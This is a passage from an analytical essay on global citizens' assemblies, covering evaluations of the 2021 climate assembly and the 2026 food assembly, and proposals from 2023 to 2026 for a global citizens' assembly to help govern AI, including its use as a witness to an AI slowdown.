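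The organisers give a more favourable account of the same discussions. Mellier and Wilson (2023), in *A Global Citizens' Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, report that 95% of members felt others respected what they said even when they disagreed. The share who said they understood other people's perspectives very well rose from 28% to 60%. The share with little or no interest in politics fell from 49% to 29%, according to the executive summary.

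These figures need some caution because there was no control group, unlike in the Australian jury on genome editing, and the response rate fell from 91% in the first survey to 70% in the last. The questionnaires were also in English, so about 60% of members answered through their hosts, who were part of the organisation and often handled members' payments. Members may well have felt respected, but that does not show that they tested each other's arguments.

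People from poorer countries did much of the work but had less say in how the assembly ran. They made up 62% of the facilitators and 85% of the notetakers. Of the ten people in charge, six were based in Europe, three in Africa and one in Asia. One of the coordinators who supported the local hosts told the evaluators that the coordinators were "the face of the Global Assembly" but had no part in decision-making.

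Taking part was also much harder for some members than for others. Everyone was due $600, which was a lot of money for some members, but others had to spend it on equipment or a safe place to connect. Payments sometimes arrived late, and a few members did not receive their full allowance. One woman in South America rode 12 km by motorbike to her host's village for the sessions, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. The evaluators recommend designing future assemblies around the members with the most difficult circumstances and letting local partners share in decisions.

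### Influence on COP26

"Docking" means connecting a citizens' deliberation, formally or informally, to an institution that can act on its results. Mellier and Wilson, who helped to start and run the Global Assembly, write that it docked into the formal arrangements of COP26. Curato and colleagues more accurately call the connection unofficial. The assembly had speaking slots at five events for accredited delegates and two for the public, but no role in the negotiations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and COP26 president Alok Sharma praised the assembly but had no obligation to act on what it said.

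The evaluators found little evidence that the assembly influenced climate policy. Mellier and Wilson largely agree, citing its minimal role in the negotiating cycle and its low media profile. A search for English-language coverage found 56 articles. Most members did not think that world leaders had dealt with the issues that mattered to them, and pessimism rose after they watched the conference.

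The organisers had expected little from COP26. They assumed institutions ignore citizens unless pressured, but they finished the Declaration too late to campaign with it. One of them told the evaluators, "We are governance people, not climate people." They had also chosen a very broad question, partly because some members of the expert committee thought citizens should give moral guidance and leave policy details to specialists. The answers were equally broad, and many resembled what environmental groups already said.

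Curato and colleagues suggest that an assembly address a single item on the negotiators' agenda. Their advice also applies to the genome proposal, which asked for general principles and had no particular negotiation in view. Such principles might still shape public debate, but negotiators could easily praise them without acting on them.

Dryzek, who wrote the foreword to the evaluation, argues that critics should compare the Global Assembly with the available alternatives, such as the UN's consultations on the Sustainable Development Goals, as well as with an ideal. It did well next to those alternatives. In 2021 it became the first to show that a lottery could bring farmers, students and restaurant workers from dozens of countries into one discussion and keep nearly all of them there for ten weeks. Whether anyone in power would listen to such an assembly remained unproven.

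### The 2026 assembly on food and climate

Mellier and Wilson wanted a permanent assembly. A coalition of governments, organisations and civil society groups called the Global Citizens' Assembly has since taken up the idea. The coalition worked with Brazil, which chaired the COP30 climate conference in November 2025, to establish a citizens' track, a standing channel that feeds citizens' deliberations into the UN climate talks. The coalition's *Global assemblies* presents the 2026 Global Assembly on Food and Climate as part of that work.

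The new assembly had 105 members from about 60 countries and territories. They considered what changes, "if any", to how people grow, share, eat and use food would give everyone enough while dealing with climate change. They met online for 14 three-hour sessions between 17 January and 14 March 2026, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective*. The sessions totalled 42 hours, compared with 68 in 2021.

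The organisers kept the lottery of places, the local hosts and the time-zone groups, but made several changes in line with the evaluators' advice. The lottery, held in September 2025, slightly favoured regions threatened by climate change. Local partners then had until early January to find candidates, which was probably still tight. The topic was narrower, and the programme included weighing who would gain and lose from each approach before drafting recommendations. This was meant to address the lack of attention to trade-offs in 2021, though the new assembly had 26 fewer hours.

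The members agreed on 22 "calls to action". Mehr Demokratie reports that they reached consensus, while the organisers say they do not try to force it. Given how polite the 2021 discussions were, it would be useful to know how much the members disagreed before they reached consensus. Outside observers could judge this better than the organisers.

The coalition also published four follow-up papers, on farming, cities, identity and health. They recommend, for example, putting farming communities at the centre of change and linking health policy with food policy. *The Global Citizens' Assembly Deep Dives* explains that these papers draw on the calls to action and on an analysis of more than 7,000 other participatory processes. Local assemblies and expert reviewers also contributed. This gives the recommendations a wider base, but a minister may struggle to tell which ideas came from the 105 members.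 The assembly's separate *22 Calls to Action* is the better guide to what its members wanted.

The assembly was better timed than the one in 2021, which took a two-day-old draft to Glasgow. Its members finished almost eight months before COP31 in November 2026. The coalition presented the results to policymakers, scientists and journalists at London Climate Action Week in June. Its summary of the assembly's impact names no government or UN body that had promised to respond. The citizens' track could provide that commitment, but only if negotiators have to respond to what comes through it.

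## Calls for a global citizens' assembly on AI, 2023 to 2026

Several people who called for a global citizens' assembly on AI between 2023 and 2026 cited the 2021 Global Assembly on climate as a precedent. They did not include the genome proposal among their examples, although one of its 25 authors helped start a coalition for public deliberation on AI.

### The first proposals, 2023 and 2024

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus told the US Congress that a government agency should regulate AI. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) objected that neither man had mentioned the public. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang was then Taiwan's digital minister.

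One proposal combined a global assembly with local ones. The global assembly would agree on the boundaries of AI and write a universal bill of rights to guide its development. Local assemblies would then write policies for their own political systems, and online platforms would collect ideas from a wider public. The UN would commission the process because it is the most likely source of global legitimacy. Leaders in AI and participatory democracy would help design and run it, along with former members of citizens' assemblies.

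The combination of global principles and local policy resembles the genome proposal, which Landemore and colleagues do not mention. They describe the 2021 climate assembly as a pilot and call the Conference on the Future of Europe a good precedent. That conference combined a multilingual website with four panels of 200 randomly selected Europeans in 2021 and 2022. It took place within an existing political union, so it is better evidence that multilingual panels can work than that the UN could organise a global one.

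*Democratising AI* (2023) gives two reasons for putting questions about AI to a random sample of people from a region or even the whole world. AI affects people across borders, and open consultations include only those who choose to respond. Random selection reduces this self-selection but doesn't remove it, since people who are picked can still decline.

Landemore next worked with Rich Wilson, who had helped to start the Global Assembly. In *Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens' Assembly*, written ahead of the World Economic Forum's 2024 meeting, Landemore and Wilson (2024) asked business leaders to support a permanent assembly that could take up AI. They hoped to launch it at a UN summit that September. They also suggested that a global citizens' assembly should join or replace the appointed members of OpenAI's board. No other proposal from this period so plainly offered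 lay people direct power over a leading AI company.

The most detailed design work came from Tim Davies and colleagues at Connected by Data, an organisation that helps communities influence how others use data. In July 2024 they held a conference workshop on how to improve on the 2021 assembly. Connected by Data's *A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly* (2024) lists the choices they presented: which AI issues to address, which international forums to influence, how to connect local and global deliberations, and how to use technology, including AI itself. Their report that September set out five options, including an independent assembly of 300 to 1,000 members.

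A larger assembly would give small countries a better chance of a seat but would be much harder to run. At the Global Assembly's cost of about $10,000 per member, 300 members would cost $3 million and 1,000 would cost $10 million, though some expenses, such as preparing the evidence, would not rise with the number of members. If members met in groups of five, editors would have to merge 60 to 200 sets of notes into one document, compared with 20 in 2021.

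Independence would let the organisers ask questions that governments and companies would rather avoid, but it would also mean that no institution had to respond to the recommendations. The 2021 assembly, the report's main precedent, had already faced this problem. The report's reference list does not include the genome paper.

### From an assembly to a citizens' track

In February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the French organisation Missions Publiques and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab launched the Global Coalition for Inclusive AI. The governments of France, Switzerland and the United Kingdom joined. *Coalition launched at AI Summit to advance citizens' perspectives* (Charbonnier and Vergne, 2025) describes a plan to involve 10,000 people from more than 100 countries through local dialogues and a global deliberative poll.

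A deliberative poll surveys a random sample before and after the participants discuss an issue. It measures what people think once they know more, while a citizens' assembly has to agree on recommendations. If the 10,000 participants were spread evenly over 100 countries, each country would have 100, enough to estimate its opinion to within about ten percentage points. The coalition's first activity was a student assembly in Paris with nearly 70 participants.

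The Citizens' Track on AI is a separate campaign for a citizens' track in international AI talks, like the one in climate talks. It grew out of a symposium alongside the India AI Impact Summit. When its organisers presented the idea in Geneva in April 2026, they promised lessons from the climate track launched at COP30, according to Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026).

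*A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies, Field Reid and colleagues, 2026) asks officials to create "docking points" where they would consider evidence from public deliberations. It also asks funders to pay for local assemblies and for the institutions needed to connect them to global ones. Evaluators found almost no sign that the 2021 climate assembly had influenced policy, which gives little support to the paper's claim that participation "cuts through geopolitical and corporate gridlock".

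The campaign launched at the Geneva Graduate Institute on 7 July 2026, the day the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance ended in the same city. At the dialogue, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said AI was too consequential for a few people to shape. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports contributions from governments, businesses and academics, but no commitment to citizens' assemblies.

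The UN dialogue's influence is also uncertain. Global Network Initiative's *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* criticizes "a glaring lack of clarity" about its purpose and its relationship to the separate series of AI summits. The co-chairs will write a summary before the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, and governments will review the UN's Global Digital Compact at the end of that year. Either occasion could be used to connect a citizens' assembly to the UN process, for instance if the co-chairs had to publish a response to citizens' recommendations.

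By September 2026, Citizens' Track on AI was holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Such assemblies can start quickly because they need no lottery, but their participants are volunteers rather than a random sample. Global citizen deliberation remains one of the campaign's goals.

### A witness to a slowdown

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), Landemore conceded that there might not be enough time to hold a global assembly before the important decisions about AI were made. A month later, she and Tang proposed that an assembly help slow AI down.

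On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He also promised independent evaluators employee-level access to Anthropic's systems. Sam Altman made the same promise within hours. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) argues that this agreement is not enough to stop the race, because American companies compete with each other and the United States competes with China. Companies and officials then use the fear that China will win as their main argument against binding regulation at home.

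Landemore and Tang compare both contests to a "stag hunt", after a parable by Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays in position. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Every hunter prefers the stag, so one leaves only after he stops trusting the others to stay. For AI, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country gains by continuing to race.

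Fairly small doubts about each rival can prevent a slowdown that everyone wants. In the stag hunt, suppose the hare is worth 40% as much as a share of the stag. A hunter should then stay only if there is more than a 40% chance that all the others will. If five others each independently have a 90% chance of staying, the chance that they all stay is 59%. If each has an 80% chance, it drops to 33%, and the hunter should go after the hare.

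Landemore and Tang therefore seek assurance rather than force. They say assurance requires verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps to its promised pace, but the companies engage them and define the risk thresholds they use, so a rival government has little reason to trust the evaluators. The witness would be a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and governments.

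This only works if the race is a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers to race even when it is certain the other will slow down. A government that believes it can win safely is in that position, and an assembly acting as a witness would not change its mind. Landemore and Tang answer that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the side that holds it. So the disagreement is mostly about how dangerous the race is. Officials in Washington and Beijing would have to accept the danger before an assembly could reassure them.

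The assembly's members couldn't inspect a model, so they would need evaluators not chosen by the companies. They would have to keep monitoring for as long as the slowdown lasted, whereas the 2021 assembly met for ten weeks. A lottery like the one in 2021 would give China more than three times as many seats as the United States. American officials might not accept that, and they might also doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely. Hosts under authoritarian governments had been wary of inviting strangers even to an assembly on climate.

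### Links to the genome proposal

None of the five proposals in the table mentions the genome paper.

| Proposal | Main precedents it names |
|---|---|
| Landemore and colleagues, 2023 | Irish and French assemblies, the 2021 Global Assembly, the Conference on the Future of Europe |
| Landemore and Wilson, 2024 | Irish and French assemblies, the 2021 Global Assembly |
| Connected by Data's five options, 2024 | The 2021 Global Assembly |
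| Charbonnier and Vergne, 2025 | "We, the Internet", a series of citizens' dialogues |
| Landemore, August 2026 | Irish and French assemblies, consultations run by AI companies |

The Citizens' Track white paper credits lessons from climate governance. No work on AI governance is known to cite the genome paper, though a footnote in an academic article could easily have been missed. Similarities in design are weak evidence of borrowing, because selection by lottery, expert briefings and small-group discussion were already common in national assemblies before 2020.

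The people involved are more closely linked. Antoine Vergne co-wrote the genome paper and is co-director of Missions Publiques, which belonged to the consortium that was to run the genome assembly. He and his organisation later helped create the Global Coalition for Inclusive AI. Missions Publiques and the coalition both support the Citizens' Track.

Vergne's writing on AI, however, draws on experience outside the genome proposal. Missions Publiques started "We, the Internet" in 2017, three years before the genome paper came out, and it involved more than 5,500 people in 77 countries. In *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, Vergne proposes standing citizens' assemblies to oversee AI, citing the French climate convention and the European Union's citizens' panels as examples.

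Other connections are looser. The Citizens' Track planned a September 2026 workshop at the Washington building of Arizona State University, which houses CSPO, the American partner in the genome project. This does not show that any ideas passed between the Citizens' Track and the genome project. The climate assembly has much stronger ties to the campaign. Wilson co-wrote the white paper, his Iswe Foundation published it, and the Global Citizens' Assembly coalition helped to organise the launch.

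### Is an assembly too slow?

Landemore still prefers national deliberations that lead up to a global citizens' assembly, but thinks they could take years. In her alternative, the AI companies' own chatbots, several of which reach about a billion people, would first ask users what they want from AI and what it should never do. AI models would combine the answers into a draft constitution within months, and people would then discuss the draft with each other online. National assemblies and a concluding global assembly would come last and could amend or replace the draft.

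Landemore acknowledges that chatbot users are an unrepresentative group and that the models might distort their answers. The *Economist* compared 25 leading models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries, and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. They also tended to understate the world's moral diversity. Landemore suggests reporting the results by region and having several models work on the draft, so that disagreements are recorded.

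These measures would not help people who don't use chatbots. An online consultation would probably miss many of the people with little money or schooling whom the 2021 assembly reached. By the time a new assembly included them, the draft would already have set the terms of the discussion.

Vergne is more optimistic about speed. He argues that panels can reconvene quickly enough to keep up with technological change, and that several could work in parallel on subjects such as safety and the economy. Convening a new panel takes longer. The 2026 food assembly took about six months from its lottery to its final session, and the genome assembly had still not met six years after it was proposed. Vergne's argument therefore supports recruiting and funding a standing panel before anyone needs it.

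### Who would have to listen?

DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes citizens' assemblies, objected in 2025 that "there is no public authority with teeth" at the global level. It prefers local and regional assemblies, close to where organisations use AI. These suit questions such as how a city should use AI in its schools, but a city can't settle a race between companies or countries. The 2023 proposal tried to cover both by combining global and local assemblies.

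Landemore replies that a global AI constitution could work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court would enforce it, but governments and campaigners would cite it, and violators' reputations would suffer. She adds that countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or preferential chip arrangements. But the countries best placed to withhold chips are among those the constitution would most need to restrain.

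One Project's *How to Make AI* goes further and calls for assemblies with the authority to set binding goals. It describes the French climate convention's recommendations as binding, but they were not. The seat on a company's board that Landemore and Wilson proposed would give citizens some power over that company, but none over its competitors.

### Company money and company questions

*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) compares projects based on deliberative democracy that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have commissioned. In one of the largest, Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022 to discuss bullying in virtual reality. These projects show that companies can pay for deliberation on a scale that few others have managed, but they also let the company choose the question and decide what to do with the answer.

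Landemore gives mixed evidence on AI companies' use of public input. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them, and in some areas its answers were less biased than those of the standard version. In January 2026, however, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models that a small internal team had written with help from outside experts and the model itself. Landemore also advised an OpenAI programme that funded ten teams to test ways of gathering public input, and she says the results never came close to what the company could have supported.

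Her plan nevertheless relies on these companies for its first stage. She wants governments and the UN to provide public funding and official standing later, so that the companies do not end up owning the process. That may be too late, since the companies would already have collected the answers and run the models that summarised them. The genome proposal's rule that funders should have no material stake in the technology would prohibit this arrangement. As a compromise, companies could provide access to their users while an independent body writes the questions and publishes the raw answers.

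### What lay people should decide

*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026) separates four tasks that people often group together as AI governance:

- **Setting values.** An assembly is well suited to deciding what a society wants from AI and how much risk it will accept in return.
- **Diagnosing a technical incident.** Specialists should do this, because it requires speed and expert knowledge, and sharing the details with an assembly could itself be dangerous.
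- **Responding to an emergency.** Officials have to act quickly, but an assembly can decide beforehand what they may and may not do.
- **Reviewing what institutions did.** An assembly can judge afterwards whether they acted legitimately.

The boundaries are less clear in practice. How much risk to accept depends partly on how likely a disaster is, and AI experts disagree widely about that. Members would need to hear from several sides of the dispute, or the experts' own priorities could narrow the discussion, as they seem to have done in 2021. Members could also make their recommendations conditional, for example by asking for a pause if evaluators find a particular ability in a model.

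The same division would make Landemore and Tang's proposed witness more practical. An assembly could set the conditions for a slowdown in advance, and evaluators it approved could test whether companies met them. A later assembly, with different members, could review the evidence and say publicly whether each side had kept its word. Some of the evidence would probably have to stay secret, so rival governments would need to trust the evaluators as well as the citizens.
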